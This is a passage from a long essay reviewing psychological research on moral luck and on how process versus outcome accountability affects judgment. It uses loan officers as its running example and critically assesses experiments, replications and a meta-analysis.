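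Lewis also relied on the fact that people willingly use lotteries to share out burdens that are hard to divide. Another set of class notes from Pomona College includes the related suggestion that a lottery might be legitimate if a society could not afford to punish everyone equally. Neither reason applies well here, since prison terms are easy to divide. A court could give Dee and Dum the same sentence, somewhere between the two they would otherwise receive.

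So the defence doesn't work, but Lewis did show that a person can support a heavier sentence for murder than for attempted murder without believing that the murderer is more to blame.

### How people judge lucky and unlucky agents

People judge punishment differently from wrongdoing. Cushman (2008), in *Crime and punishment*, compared how moral judgments were affected by what a person believed, what she wanted, what she caused and what happened. Judgments of whether an act was wrong depended mainly on the person's beliefs and desires, while judgments of blame and punishment also depended on whether she had caused harm.

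Kneer and Machery tested whether these effects persist when people consider both cases together. In their story, a mother running a bath leaves her two-year-old son beside it for five minutes while she answers the phone. She returns to find him safe in one version and drowned in the other. A group of 196 Americans read one version each, and another group of 95 read both.

| Judgment | Effect size, one version each | Effect size, both versions | Share judging both mothers alike |
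|---|---|---|---|
| How wrong | 0.44 | 0.16 | 89% |
| How blameworthy | 0.39 | 0.24 | 87% |
| How impermissible | 0.26 (not significant) | 0.06 (not significant) | 96% |
| How much punishment | 0.79 | 0.47 | 64% |

Most people who saw both versions therefore thought the mothers equally blameworthy, though many still wanted to punish the unlucky mother more. The pattern held in a second story, about a toymaker who fails to test his paint for lead. Of 320 people who read both endings, 83 per cent thought him equally blameworthy whether or not children died, but only 55 per cent thought he deserved the same punishment in both cases.

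Kneer and Machery go a little too far in concluding that the puzzle largely disappears because few people believe that Sally is more to blame than John. They asked how blameworthy each mother was "for leaving her son alone", and someone could think that the mother whose son died was also to blame for his death and still give both mothers the same rating. People may also have wanted to look consistent when they rated the two side by side.

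People's answers to more general questions partly resolve these worries. The researchers asked another 121 people, who had read neither story, about two people who do the same thing in the same frame of mind but get different results by chance. About three quarters agreed that the two were equally blameworthy. But these studies concern only luck in results, so they don't address Nagel's problem about circumstances and character.

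The answers also seem to differ from those in Aiyer and colleagues' replication of the bypass study, where most participants said that results should count in judging a decision. This may be because Kneer and Machery told people that chance alone had produced the bad outcome, whereas people might take a patient's death as evidence about the physician's decision.

### Why a bad result makes someone look careless

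In everyday life, people usually see only what happened, so Kneer and Machery gave each of 566 people only one version of the bath story. Those who read that the boy drowned put the probability of an accident at 59 per cent on average, compared with 47 per cent among those who read that he was safe. People who read that he drowned were also more likely to say that the mother should have known the risk was high. But the two groups gave similar answers about what she knew or believed. The outcome seems to have changed people's view of how dangerous her choice was, and so how negligent she was.

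Kneer and Skoczeń, in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias* (2023), examined this explanation in ten preregistered experiments with 2,043 participants. In the main story, a strawberry farmer houses her workers near a river and spends the year's flood protection money on new kitchens for them. Depending on the version, either no flood comes or a sudden downpour floods the houses and kills a worker and his two children.

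Among 169 people who each read one ending, the flood raised blame by 0.70 standard deviations and punishment by 1.18. A statistical analysis suggested that the flood increased blame by making people think it had been more predictable and the farmer more negligent. Those two judgments explained only about a third of the effect on punishment. Such analyses can't prove which judgment came first, since someone who already blames the farmer may exaggerate the risk to justify that blame.

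A better test changes the perceived probability directly. In another experiment, an expert witness stated that the chance of a flood that year had been 5 per cent. The two groups then gave similar ratings of the farmer's negligence, and the effects on blame and punishment fell to 0.38 and 0.63. This is good evidence that perceived risk causes much of the difference in blame. The experiment may understate the role of perceived risk, because more than half of the participants still put the probability above 5 per cent.

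Two easier remedies had mixed results. Asking people to estimate the probability before they learned the outcome did not reliably reduce the effect. Showing them both possible outcomes before telling them which had happened worked better, cutting the effect on blame from 0.94 to 0.48 and on punishment from 1.22 to 0.44. This offers some hope for the bank manager who tries to judge a loan as he would have if the borrower had repaid, although participants were shown both outcomes and he would have to imagine one of them.

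Some of the influence of results on blame may be reasonable. Nobes and colleagues (2023) found that bad outcomes increase blame mainly by making people seem more negligent, and they discuss whether this is hindsight bias or a rational response to new information. It is hard to accept that the response is rational when an expert has already stated the risk.

### Punishing accidents to teach

People punish more after a bad result even when the risk is clear. *They should have known better* reports two studies of a careless driver, the second with 341 participants. Most people punished the driver heavily only if she had both been negligent and caused harm.

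People behave similarly when real money is at stake. In a 2009 experiment by Cushman, Anna Dreber and colleagues, one player chose which of several dice to roll to divide $10 with another player. Each die made a selfish, fair or generous split more likely, but any die could produce any of the three. The second player could then add up to $9 to the first player's earnings or take up to $9 away, at no cost to himself. The Harvard Gazette (2009) reports that the second player's response depended more on the actual split than on the first player's intention.

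Cushman suggests that people punish accidents to teach. In an interview with The Hindu, he compared an accident to a "teachable moment", such as when a child breaks a teacup and her parent can show her what matters. On this view, people judge someone's intentions to decide whether to associate with her, and punish bad results to change her behavior.

Martin and Cushman (2016), in *Why we forgive what can't be controlled*, compared a person who freely chose to do the right thing but accidentally caused harm with one who was forced to do the same thing. People punished the first more. This fits the idea that punishment is meant to teach, since it can't teach someone to choose better if they had no choice. It would be odd if punishment measured wickedness, because the first person had chosen well. The evidence is indirect, because people may also have thought that the forced person played less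 of a part in causing the harm.

*The Adaptive Logic of Moral Luck* (2018), a Harvard dissertation, develops the idea that condemning accidents serves an adaptive purpose. This might explain where the habit came from, but a useful habit can still be unfair. And if the purpose of punishing accidents is to teach people, that justifies only as much punishment as it takes to change their behaviour, which may be much less than an angry victim wants.

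### Blaming, compensating and teaching

A judge can have three different purposes in holding Sally responsible, and the child's death matters to each for a different reason. If he wants to know how much to blame her, the death is useful only as evidence of how carelessly she drove. Once he knows she and John took the same risk, he should blame them equally.

Compensation depends on the harm. The parents have lost a child and may have a funeral to pay for, and someone has to decide who bears the cost. John has harmed nobody, so he has nothing to compensate for. Sally can owe the family a great deal without being any more blameworthy than he is. Even Williams's lorry driver, who did nothing wrong, might reasonably feel that he should do something for the family, and a society could decide that his insurer should pay them.

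When the purpose is to teach, the death gives the judge an opportunity, because Sally will probably never pay closer attention to the dangers of drunk driving than she does now, and other drivers may listen too. But John needs the same lesson, and he may have learned the opposite by getting home safely. Random breath tests can teach him about the dangers before anyone dies.

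## How having to justify a decision changes judgment

A loan officer who expects her manager to question her may check her reasoning more carefully, or she may choose whatever is easiest to defend.

Researchers have found that having to justify a decision can improve judgment or make it worse. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews the evidence on when accountability reduces bias, has no effect or increases bias. Hall (2015) lists studies linking accountability to more age stereotyping, wasted resources and flawed performance reviews. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist behind much of this research, said in an interview published by Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment.

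### What the audience wants and what one has already done

According to Psych Safety's *Accountability*, a core assumption of Tetlock's 1985 essay on the subject is that people want the approval and respect of those they answer to. Tetlock also assumes that people avoid thinking harder than they need to. In his explanation, how they respond to accountability depends on whether they know what the audience wants and whether they have already committed themselves.

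Suppose the loan officer knows that her manager likes lending to farmers. When a farmer applies, the easiest way for her to please the manager is to recommend the loan, which she can do without thinking much about the farmer's finances. Tetlock calls this shortcut the acceptability heuristic, which means taking the position the audience is most likely to accept.

If a new manager arrives whose views she doesn't know, she can't use that shortcut. She has to imagine what critics might say against making the loan and against refusing it. Tetlock calls this pre-emptive self-criticism. It can change her decision, because she may think of an objection she can't answer.

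Once she has made the loan, however, admitting a mistake would be embarrassing. She may think just as hard as before, but about how to defend what she did.

*Balancing Fairness and Efficiency* (Self, Mitchell and colleagues, 2015) describes a study of performance ratings by Mero, Guidice and Brownlee that fits this explanation. Some raters had to answer to the people they rated, who presumably wanted good marks. These raters inflated their ratings by emphasising the positive parts of the performance. Raters who had to answer to a graduate student running the study considered good and bad performance alike, and their ratings were more accurate.

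Self and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 297 business students acted as personnel managers and sorted applicants for a junior management job. They saw each applicant's photograph, years of experience and scores on two tests. Some students expected to answer for choosing fairly, some expected to answer for increasing diversity, and the rest did not expect to answer for anything.

The students held accountable for diversity favoured women and minority applicants, especially when the white men in the pool were better qualified. Those held accountable for fairness showed no such bias and relied mainly on qualifications. An employer who wants a more diverse workforce might be happy with the first group's choices, but the experiment shows how far a known preference can shift people's attention away from other evidence.

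In the interview, Tetlock said that for accountability to improve judgment, people must expect to answer to an audience that they respect and whose views they don't know, and they must not feel pressed to justify what they have already said or done. He called this "predecisional accountability to an unknown audience". Few employees are in that position, because most know roughly what their boss thinks and have past decisions to defend.

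### Throwing good money after bad

Past decisions matter most when a project is failing. Suppose a bank has lent $1 million for a hotel that is half built. The builder needs another $500,000, which would add only $400,000 to what the bank can recover. The bank should refuse, because lending more would lose it another $100,000. But the officer who approved the first loan may want to continue, since stopping would mean admitting that the loan failed. Psychologists call this escalating commitment.

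Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, compared several ways to keep people from putting more money into a course of action that is going badly. They gave people bad news about one and measured how much more they invested in it. The three methods that worked best were setting a minimum target, making a bad result less threatening, and holding people accountable for how they decided. Holding people accountable for the outcome tended to make them invest more.

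This can be reconciled with Tetlock's explanation, even though people in a failing project have already committed themselves. Someone who answers for her process can still look good by responding sensibly to the bad news. If she answers for the outcome, she can look good only if the project recovers, so she has a reason to keep investing in it.

The 1992 result may not be real. In *Effects of process and outcome accountability on escalating commitment*, Schulz-Hardt, Rollwage and colleagues (2021) set out to study what happens when people answer for both process and outcome. They copied the 1992 materials and procedure as closely as they could, but neither kind of accountability had any effect. A second experiment, with more participants and a stronger form of accountability than the original, again found no effect. After these two failures, the 1992 experiment is weak support for process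 accountability.

Escalation may also be less dependable than psychologists once thought. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists one mixed and one failed attempt to repeat the 1976 experiment by Staw that began the research. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found partial support. If people escalate only sometimes, some experiments will contain little escalation for accountability to reduce.

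### Forecasters, interviewers and investors

Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996) compared the two forms of accountability on probability judgments. The process group expected an interview about how they had made their judgments, while the outcome group could earn a bonus for accuracy. Patil and colleagues report that process accountability made people better calibrated. A loan officer is well calibrated if, for example, about 90 per cent of the borrowers she gives a 90 per cent chance of repaying do repay. If only 75 per cent do, she is overconfident.

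One proposed explanation is stress. People who answer for a result they can't fully control may become anxious and think more rigidly, while people who answer for their method know they will be safe if they can defend it.

Brtek and Motowidlo (2002) had people watch 30 taped interviews and rate the answers to one of the questions. According to Self and colleagues, one group expected to meet the experimenters and justify how they had rated the interviewees, a second expected the experimenters to compare their ratings with those of experts, a third expected both, and a fourth expected neither. Brtek and Motowidlo then checked how well the ratings matched supervisors' assessments of the interviewees' performance.

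Process accountability made the ratings more valid, apparently because people paid closer attention to the interviews. Outcome accountability made them less valid. But the outcome group was trying to match the experts, while the researchers scored it against the supervisors. If experts and supervisors valued different things, trying to match the experts could have lowered the group's scores. An employer who judges recruiters by how their recruits perform does not create this problem.

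Pitesa and Thau (2013) studied people who invest on someone else's behalf. Such an agent's interests can easily conflict with the client's. Suppose an investment is equally likely to gain $100 or lose $140, and the agent keeps 10 per cent of any gain but bears none of the loss. On average the agent makes $5, while the client loses $25 (half of the $140 loss, less half of the client's $90 share of the gain).

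In simulated investments, some agents expected to explain to the experimenter how they had decided, and others what outcome they anticipated from their choice. According to Self and colleagues, outcome accountability increased the number of risky choices likely to benefit the agent at the client's expense, while process accountability reduced it by weakening the agents' sense that they had the power to do as they liked.

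This is useful evidence that having to explain a decision can restrain selfishness as well as carelessness. It is weaker evidence against outcome accountability as a bank would practise it, because the agents had to explain an expected result, whereas a bank would wait and hold its employees responsible for the actual loss.

### When careful attention does harm

Paying attention to more information helps only if the information is relevant. Suppose a borrower's income and credit record indicate a 95 per cent chance that she will repay, and the loan officer then learns that she has two brothers. The estimate should stay at 95 per cent. But if the officer treats the brothers as neutral evidence, worth 50 per cent, and averages that with the original 95, the estimate falls to about 73 per cent.

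Irrelevant facts weaken the influence of relevant ones on people's judgments, which psychologists call the dilution effect. Tetlock and Boettger (1989) found that accountability made it worse. They asked people to predict students' grades, and those who expected to justify their predictions gave more weight to details that had nothing to do with grades. These participants were probably trying to be thorough, since people who don't know what their audience will ask about may feel safer if they have considered everything.

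People who have to justify a choice may also prefer the option that is easiest to argue for. Suppose a bank is choosing between a cheap computer system and a faster, more expensive one. A salesman then offers a third system that costs as much as the fast one but runs more slowly. This gives the buyer an easy reason to choose the fast system, which is clearly better than the third. Patil and colleagues cite a 2006 study by Slaughter, Bagger and Li in which pressure to justify procedures led people to choose this way, which is known as the decoy effect.

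Both results pose a problem for the view that accountability works by making people think more. Participants may have thought harder and still judged worse, because they were looking for something to say in their defense.

### Two unfair comparisons

Most process accountability experiments are vague about the method participants are expected to follow, so they are a poor guide to how people decide in a bank with a rulebook. Patil and colleagues add that participants held accountable for outcomes usually did know the standard they would be judged against, such as the predictions of a statistical model, the ratings of supposed experts or the opinions of teammates.

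According to Tetlock's theory, this difference could produce much of the result by itself. The process group had to guess its audience's views, which should make people more self-critical. The experiments may therefore show the benefit of not knowing what the audience wants, regardless of whether the audience asks about process or outcome.

Most process groups expected an interview, which may also have led them to think that the researchers valued their contribution, while many people in the outcome groups expected only a bonus. When an outcome group did get an interview, the purpose was for its members to explain why they had succeeded or failed.

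Small changes in wording can have a similar effect. Patil and colleagues contrast "justify/defend your views" with "help us to understand why you see things as you do". The first request may lead a person to prepare for an attack, while the second may make her feel free to mention her doubts. Her response may also depend on whether she expects to face teammates, neutral experts or members of a rival group.

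Process accountability can easily be disrespectful too. If a manager checks every step of an officer's work, she may conclude that he thinks she is lazy or incompetent. Patil and colleagues cite experiments in which close monitoring made people less creative and less trustworthy. A bank that watched its officers this way would probably lose some of the benefits found in the laboratory.

A fairer experiment would offer both groups an equally respectful interview and tell either both or neither what standard the interviewer will use. Even then, the better form of accountability might depend on the type of task, as de Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga found in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011). *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* reports advantages for each form among forecasters.

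### Regulators and advertising staff

Most of these experiments used students or other volunteers with no experience of the task. *Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes* (2022) describes a more realistic test with professional regulators and a comparison group of students. The 248 participants received a case with conflicting and incomplete information, and the experiment varied how accountable they were for their judgment.

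Regulators who were held accountable took longer, remembered the information more accurately and were better at avoiding recency bias, which means giving too much weight to whatever one read last. This suggests that experienced professionals still benefit from having to explain themselves. But these measures concern how the regulators judged, and someone can do well on all three and still reach the wrong conclusion. The regulators were also significantly more accurate than the students, so expertise mattered as well.

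Professionals also know more about what their colleagues want to hear. A creative director, for example, presumably knows which research findings her team will welcome. Brown (1999), in *Do the Right Thing*, simulated a meeting about advertising copy with account managers, researchers and creative staff from several agencies. Accountability could lead them to emphasise information that was acceptable to the people they felt they answered to, rather than the most accurate information.

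### Judging wrongdoers who help us

More recent experiments tested how accountability affects a bias that people may not notice in themselves. Lu, Miazek and Bocian (2025), in *Testing Education and Accountability as Moderators of the Self-Interest Bias*, studied people's tendency to think better of a wrongdoer whose wrongdoing benefits them. They preregistered all five studies and recruited American participants online.

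In one study, people copied out tongue twisters and were then told that they had made nearly twice as many mistakes as another participant. A "decider" then divided a penalty between the two. Some people received the smaller share, which was unfair in their favor, while others received the larger share, which was fair. The other participant and the decider did not exist. Everyone rated the decider's moral character from 1 to 7, and half had been told at the start that they would have to give reasons.

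Two more studies used stories about wrongdoers, such as a student who cheats in an exam or a politician who takes bribes. In some versions, the participant stood to gain from the wrongdoing. Accountable participants expected a recorded interview after giving their ratings. The averages below combine accountable and unaccountable participants.

| Task | Participants | What accountable people expected | Average rating when the rater benefited | Average rating otherwise |
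|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for mistakes | 967 | To give written reasons | 4.33 | 4.13 |
| Stories | 644 | An interview about their reasons | 3.10 | 2.73 |
| Stories | 641 | An interview about their reasoning or about the accuracy of their ratings | 3.04 | 2.67 |

In each study, people were a little kinder to a wrongdoer who had helped them, and accountability did not significantly reduce the difference. The last study compared process and outcome accountability directly, and neither had a significant effect on it. In another study, Lu and colleagues asked half of the 628 participants to justify their ratings by standards such as justice. This did not significantly reduce the difference either, but everyone in that study was accountable, so it can't show whether accountability is better than no accountability.

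These results are a problem for Tetlock's theory because the experiments met most of his conditions. People knew in advance that they would have to explain themselves, and they had no obvious way to tell what the experimenter thought. But imagining a critic's objections helps only if people think of the right one. Someone who doesn't realise that she likes the decider for saving her money is unlikely to prepare an answer to that objection. She will more easily find a respectable reason for her rating, such as that the decider seemed honest.

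If this is the explanation, telling people about the bias should reduce it. In a separate study of the tongue-twister task, participants who were not told about the bias rated the unfair decider who favoured them at 4.35 and the fair one at 3.88. Those who had read a short explanation of the bias rated them at 4.06 and 4.32, a difference small enough to be due to chance. But the same explanation did not significantly reduce the bias when Lu and colleagues tried it with the stories, so it is uncertain whether telling people about the bias works.

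The experiments may also have missed a real benefit of accountability. In the first study with stories, accountable people rated their expectation of having to explain themselves at 5.50 out of 7, but the unaccountable group also averaged above the midpoint, at 4.61. The study therefore compared people who strongly expected questions with people who expected them somewhat. The study with 641 participants divided them into twelve groups of about 53, too few to detect a modest reduction in a small bias.

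Anonymous online participants may not care much what an experimenter thinks of them. Lu and colleagues cite earlier research in which expecting an interview removed a related bias, the tendency to judge people as more moral when they share one's attitudes. They recommend testing accountability to supervisors, peers or the public, where a poor explanation could damage a person's reputation.

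## When explaining one's reasoning helps and when it hurts accuracy

A loan officer who has to explain her decisions will probably look for reasons she can state. This should improve her accuracy if those reasons predict repayment, but may reduce it if she judges borrowers better by comparing them, half consciously, with past borrowers. Psychologists have tested this idea by varying the kind of task people have to explain.

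### Elemental and configural tasks

In an elemental task, the effects of the cues add up. Suppose 60 per cent of borrowers with no steady job and high debts repay their loans. A steady job adds 20 percentage points and low debts add 10, so a borrower with both has a 90 per cent chance of repaying. A loan officer can learn the value of each cue separately, because a steady job adds 20 points however much the borrower owes.

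In a configural task, the meaning of one cue depends on the others. Suppose shopkeepers with rising sales repay 90 per cent of large loans and 80 per cent of small ones, while those with falling sales repay 60 per cent of large loans and 70 per cent of small ones. A large loan is a good sign if sales are rising and a bad sign if they are falling. If all four combinations are equally common, shopkeepers repay 75 per cent of both large and small loans, so a loan officer who looked only at loan size would wrongly conclude that it doesn't matter.

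### Weighing cues and remembering cases

In *Contingencies* (2011), a dissertation on how people learn to make predictions, De Langhe imagines two experts forecasting sales of a new mobile phone. The first expects moderate sales because the phone's long battery life will attract buyers but its awkward software will put them off. The second makes the same forecast because the phone resembles one released a few months earlier that sold moderately well. Psychologists call the first expert's method cue abstraction and the second's exemplar memory.

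A person who relies on exemplar memory in effect averages past cases, giving more weight to similar ones. Suppose a new borrower reminds the officer of two earlier borrowers, one who repaid everything and one who repaid 40 per cent. If she gives the first case twice the weight because it is more similar, she will expect the new borrower to repay about 80 per cent.

Cue abstraction works well only if the cues' effects roughly add up. Exemplar memory can work in either kind of task, as long as similar cases have similar results. But a rule is much easier to explain. A manager can check a rule like "Low debts add 10 points." The officer may be able to say that a borrower reminds her of a baker she once lent to, but she probably can't say how similar the two are, or which other borrowers influenced her without coming to mind. Her manager may also think that this resemblance is a poor reason to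 lend. Having to explain herself could therefore push her towards rules, even in a configural task where they work badly.

### Predicting which phones will be popular

In three experiments by de Langhe and colleagues, process accountability led to better judgments than outcome accountability in elemental tasks but not in configural ones. In the first experiment, which the dissertation also reports, 131 students predicted how popular eight phones would be with elderly customers, on a scale from 0 to 8. The phones covered every combination of two colours, two shapes and two numbers of buttons. Students saw each phone 15 times and learned its actual score after each prediction.

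Students in the process group expected an interview about how they had made their predictions, and the researchers told them that accuracy would not count. Students in the outcome group expected to be judged on accuracy alone. All the students signed a form allowing the researchers to show their evaluations to other participants and instructors.

For about half the students, popularity followed an additive formula: 1 + 3A + 2B + C, where each letter is 1 if the phone has one version of a feature and 0 if it has the other. For the rest, it was 7 − ⅔(S − 4)², where S is the result of the first formula. The researchers also added some random variation, which the table leaves out.

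| A | B | C | Popularity in the elemental task | Popularity in the configural task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 4.3 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 6.3 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 7.0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 7.0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 6.3 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4.3 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 |

In the elemental task, feature A always adds 3 points. In the configural task, A raises popularity from 1 to 7 if the phone has neither B nor C, and lowers it from 7 to 1 if the phone has both. The four phones with A and the four without it have the same average popularity, about 4.7, and the same is true of B and C, so no additive rule can do better than predicting 4.7 for every phone.

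The researchers measured each student's typical error in a way that counts large misses more heavily than small ones. In the elemental task, the process group's error was roughly 1.27 points and the outcome group's was roughly 1.47, a difference of about two thirds of a standard deviation. In the configural task, the two groups did about equally well.

The process group also reported working more systematically, with an average of 3.82 on a five-point scale compared with 3.54. Students who reported being more systematic made smaller errors in the elemental task, but not in the configural task. De Langhe concludes that process accountability makes people better at finding rules but does not change their memory for cases. If it had improved their memory, the process group should have done better in both tasks.

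But the students may have found the configural task too hard. Someone who predicted 4.7 every time would have had an error of 2.3, even without the random variation, and the students' error averaged 2.35 over the whole task. They improved between the first round and the last, but most had evidently learned little, so neither form of accountability had much chance to help. The result is weak evidence about how accountability affects people who have mastered a configural task, such as experienced loan officers.

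In the other two experiments, the effects depended on people's analytical intelligence and on how much they tended to reason things through. According to Hoffmann and her co-authors, whose own experiments are described below, people who scored low on rational thinking applied rules more consistently when they were accountable for their process. Process accountability may therefore mainly help people who would not otherwise be methodical.

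In *Hour of Judgment* (2021), another dissertation from Erasmus University Rotterdam, Sluga repeated the elemental task with students from the same university, after De Langhe had reviewed the materials. The process group again predicted somewhat more accurately and reported thinking more methodically. But both effects were about half as large as in the original, and too imprecisely estimated to rule out no effect.

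Sluga also created a version in which two of the four features had no effect on popularity. Sluga found no evidence that this version put the process group at a disadvantage, even though accountability can lead people to give weight to irrelevant details. Unlike the students predicting grades in the earlier research on dilution, these participants received feedback after each prediction, which may have helped them learn what to ignore.

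### Explaining compared with not explaining

If people judge more accurately under process accountability than under outcome accountability, the reason may be that outcome accountability lowers accuracy, rather than that explaining one's reasoning raises it. *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use* (Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen, 2017) compared people who had to explain their judgments with people who did not.

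In the first experiment, 144 people learned to estimate the toxicity of imaginary bugs, on a scale from 0 to 50, from the length of the bugs' legs, antennae and wings and the number of spots on their backs. The task was configural because the formula for toxicity multiplied some of these features together. Earlier studies had found that people often solve this task by remembering previous bugs.

Participants made 250 estimates with feedback. After 20 of these, chosen at random, one group had to explain the estimate well enough for another person to reproduce it. A second group had to break the estimate down by how much each feature contributed, and a control group did neither. Everyone then judged 15 new bugs without feedback.

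| Task | Group | Participants | Error on new bugs | Share best described by rule use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | Explained estimates | 49 | 6.2 | 49% |
| Configural | Divided estimates by feature | 47 | 5.7 | 36% |
| Configural | Control | 48 | 5.5 | 44% |
| Elemental | Explained estimates | 55 | 6.2 | 78% |
| Elemental | Control | 55 | 5.8 | 87% |

In the configural task, people who relied on memory made more accurate estimates than those who relied on rules. If explaining had pushed people towards rules, it should have made them less accurate, but there was no clear sign of a shift towards rules or a drop in accuracy. Hoffmann and colleagues used Bayes factors to calculate that the errors on new bugs were between five and six times as likely if the three groups did not differ as if they did.

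The second experiment, with another 110 people, showed no benefit from explaining, even though it used an additive formula, which should have produced one. The group that explained its estimates did slightly worse on the new bugs, and the data were about 11 times as likely if explaining made no difference as if it improved accuracy.

Explaining made people expect to be further from the correct answer, but their confidence had recovered by the next bug. People who gave better explanations did not make noticeably better estimates. Most explanations mentioned superficial features, which suggests that people had little insight into how they made their estimates.

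Hoffmann and colleagues suggest that outcome accountability makes people worse at elemental tasks, which would explain why process accountability looked better in the earlier experiments. A 1986 study by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen, described in De Langhe's dissertation, fits this explanation. The researchers asked people to predict which students had graduated with honours from their grades in three courses. They told participants that one rule, predicting honours for anyone with at least two A grades, would be right 70 per cent of the time. People whose evaluation and rewards depended on accuracy abandoned the rule more often and did worse as a result.

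Overruling an imperfect rule can make decisions less accurate. Suppose the officer's best rule is right 70 per cent of the time. If she overrules it in one case out of five without knowing when it fails, her accuracy falls to 62 per cent (80 per cent of 70, plus 20 per cent of 30). Someone who answers only for results may find it hard to accept being wrong in three cases out of ten, and may keep looking for a better rule that does not exist.

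One problem with this account is that Hoffmann and colleagues paid everyone for accuracy on every estimate, so even the control group had a reason to worry about results. Adding a duty to explain did not help. The duty was also light, since participants gave only 20 explanations in 250 trials, to a reader they never met. An interview might have had more effect. But any benefit large enough to matter to an employer should have shown up at least faintly in the elemental task, and there the participants who had to explain did slightly worse than the control group.

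### Faces, first impressions and sudden insights

Describing something that is hard to put into words, such as a face, can make people worse at recognizing it. In *Verbal Overshadowing of Visual Memories*, Schooler and Engstler-Schooler (1990) showed people a video of a bank robbery. People who then described the robber's face were about 25 percentage points less likely to pick him out of a line-up than people who had done an unrelated task. Psychologists call this effect verbal overshadowing. One explanation is that people start to rely on their description, which leaves out much of what they saw.

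In 2014, many laboratories jointly repeated this experiment in preregistered studies. When people described the robber straight after the video, they were 4 percentage points less likely to identify him than people who had not described him. When they waited 20 minutes and described him just before the line-up, the difference was 16 points. The effect is therefore real but smaller than the first result suggested, and it depends heavily on timing.

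This research bears only indirectly on accountability, because a witness describing a face is not justifying a judgment. The group that divided its estimates by feature provides a closer test, since its members had to put a configural judgment into analytical terms. They did no worse than the control group, but unlike witnesses, they had feedback to correct them during training.

Research by the psychologist Timothy Wilson and others comes closer to studying justification. In a 1995 study described by De Langhe, people formed an impression of someone from 14 descriptions. The researchers later prompted them with positive or negative thoughts about that person, then asked some participants to analyse why they liked or disliked the person and others to recall as many of the person's past actions as possible. Those who recalled actions relied more on their original impression, while those who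 analysed their reasons were more influenced by the prompted thoughts. A loan officer preparing for an interview with her manager could make the same mistake if the reasons that come to mind most easily are not the most important.

Being watched can also impair some kinds of learning. Hoffmann and colleagues describe a 2011 study by DeCaro and others in which filming people made them worse at learning categories that required combining several pieces of information, but not those defined by simple rules. People who knew they were being filmed seem to have kept looking for rules when there were none.

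The same worry applies to problems that people solve by sudden insight, because careful analysis may keep them working on the wrong version of the problem. In one type, the solver corrects a false equation made of matchsticks by moving a single stick. "III = III + III" looks impossible until one notices that moving a stick in the plus sign turns it into an equals sign. In another type, the solver looks for a word that links three others, such as "cheese" for "cottage", "Swiss" and "cake". Sluga cites a study in which patients with damage to the front of the brain, an area associated with deliberate control, did better than healthy people on a difficult type of matchstick problem.

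According to Sluga, Philip Eskenazi found that people did worse on word problems under process accountability than under no accountability. Sluga therefore predicted that people answering for outcomes would solve more insight problems than people answering for their process. Sluga's experiments gave mixed results, with some preliminary support from the word problems, and Sluga concluded that the theory behind the prediction was inadequate. It is still uncertain whether having to explain one's method hinders insight. Eskenazi's result compares process accountability with no accountability, so it doesn't show whether outcome accountability does less harm.

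### Following a standard practice that does not fit

In all the experiments described so far, people who had to explain themselves could choose their own method. Patil, Tetlock and Mellers (2017), in *Accountability systems and group norms*, instead studied people who knew of a standard practice. They asked participants to predict how well job applicants would perform on a task, which required orderly work in one experiment and abstract thinking in another. Sluga reports that when process accountability came with a standard that was wrong for the task, people who answered for outcomes did better.

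This supports the earlier argument that the value of process accountability depends on how good the procedure is. Unlike the students in the phone experiments, an employee may know which method fits the case and still follow the standard one because it is easier to defend.

### Simple and complex tasks in a meta-analysis

Sharon, Drach-Zahavy and Srulovici (2022), in *The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance*, combined nine experiments from seven papers and found no significant overall difference in performance between process and outcome accountability. In the pooled results, performance was 0.09 standard deviations better under outcome accountability, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.21 better to 0.03 worse.

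They then divided the experiments by task complexity. Outcome accountability did better by 0.48 standard deviations in the six experiments they classed as complex, while process accountability did better by 0.96 in the three they classed as simple. They argue that this is because attending to one's process takes mental effort, which people can spare on a simple task but not on a complex one.

The researchers' sorting of the tasks into simple and complex is hard to defend. Two doctoral candidates in nursing rated each task from 0 to 3 on how many actions it required, how much those actions had to be coordinated, and how much the situation changed. According to the paper, a task counted as complex if its mean rating was 2 or 3. But no task received more than 1 on any aspect, so all nine should have been simple. The researchers seem to have used the total instead. The two tasks in the experiments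 by Patil, Tetlock and Mellers fell into opposite groups because of a single point.

The complexity ratings are also odd. Predicting the popularity of phones scored as high as a tournament in forecasting world events, while thinking up ideas for new products scored zero. Complexity in this sense also differs from whether a task is elemental or configural. A loan decision with 30 cues is complex, but it is still elemental if the cues simply add up. A loan decision with only two cues involves very little work, but it is configural if the cues interact.

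The results also varied widely within each group. Real differences between experiments, rather than chance, accounted for an estimated 84 per cent of the variation among simple tasks and 92 per cent among complex ones. An average of three results that differ this much is a poor predictor of what a fourth experiment would find. The reported confidence intervals are as narrow as they would be if every experiment in a group measured the same effect. By a rough calculation, allowing the true effect to vary between experiments would widen the interval for complex tasks enough to include zero.

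The data have problems too. Sharon and her co-authors left out the experiments by Siegel-Jacobs and Yates, which had favoured process accountability, because the published paper lacked the necessary figures and they could not reach its authors. Their table of studies lists 80 people in one group and none in the other for Brtek and Motowidlo's interview experiment, and it gives one of two experiments by Davis and others the same group sizes as the forecasting tournament, 207 and 215. The table's rows add up to 1,362 participants, but the text reports 1,080. The width of the confidence intervals fits a total of about 1,000, so the Davis error is probably confined to the table. But the two Davis entries describe people's first and second attempts at the same simulation, so the same people may have been counted twice.

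Sharon and her co-authors suggest outcome accountability for hospital nurses and process accountability for community nurses. None of the nine experiments included health workers, and most used students in laboratories, so the evidence is much too weak to support that advice.

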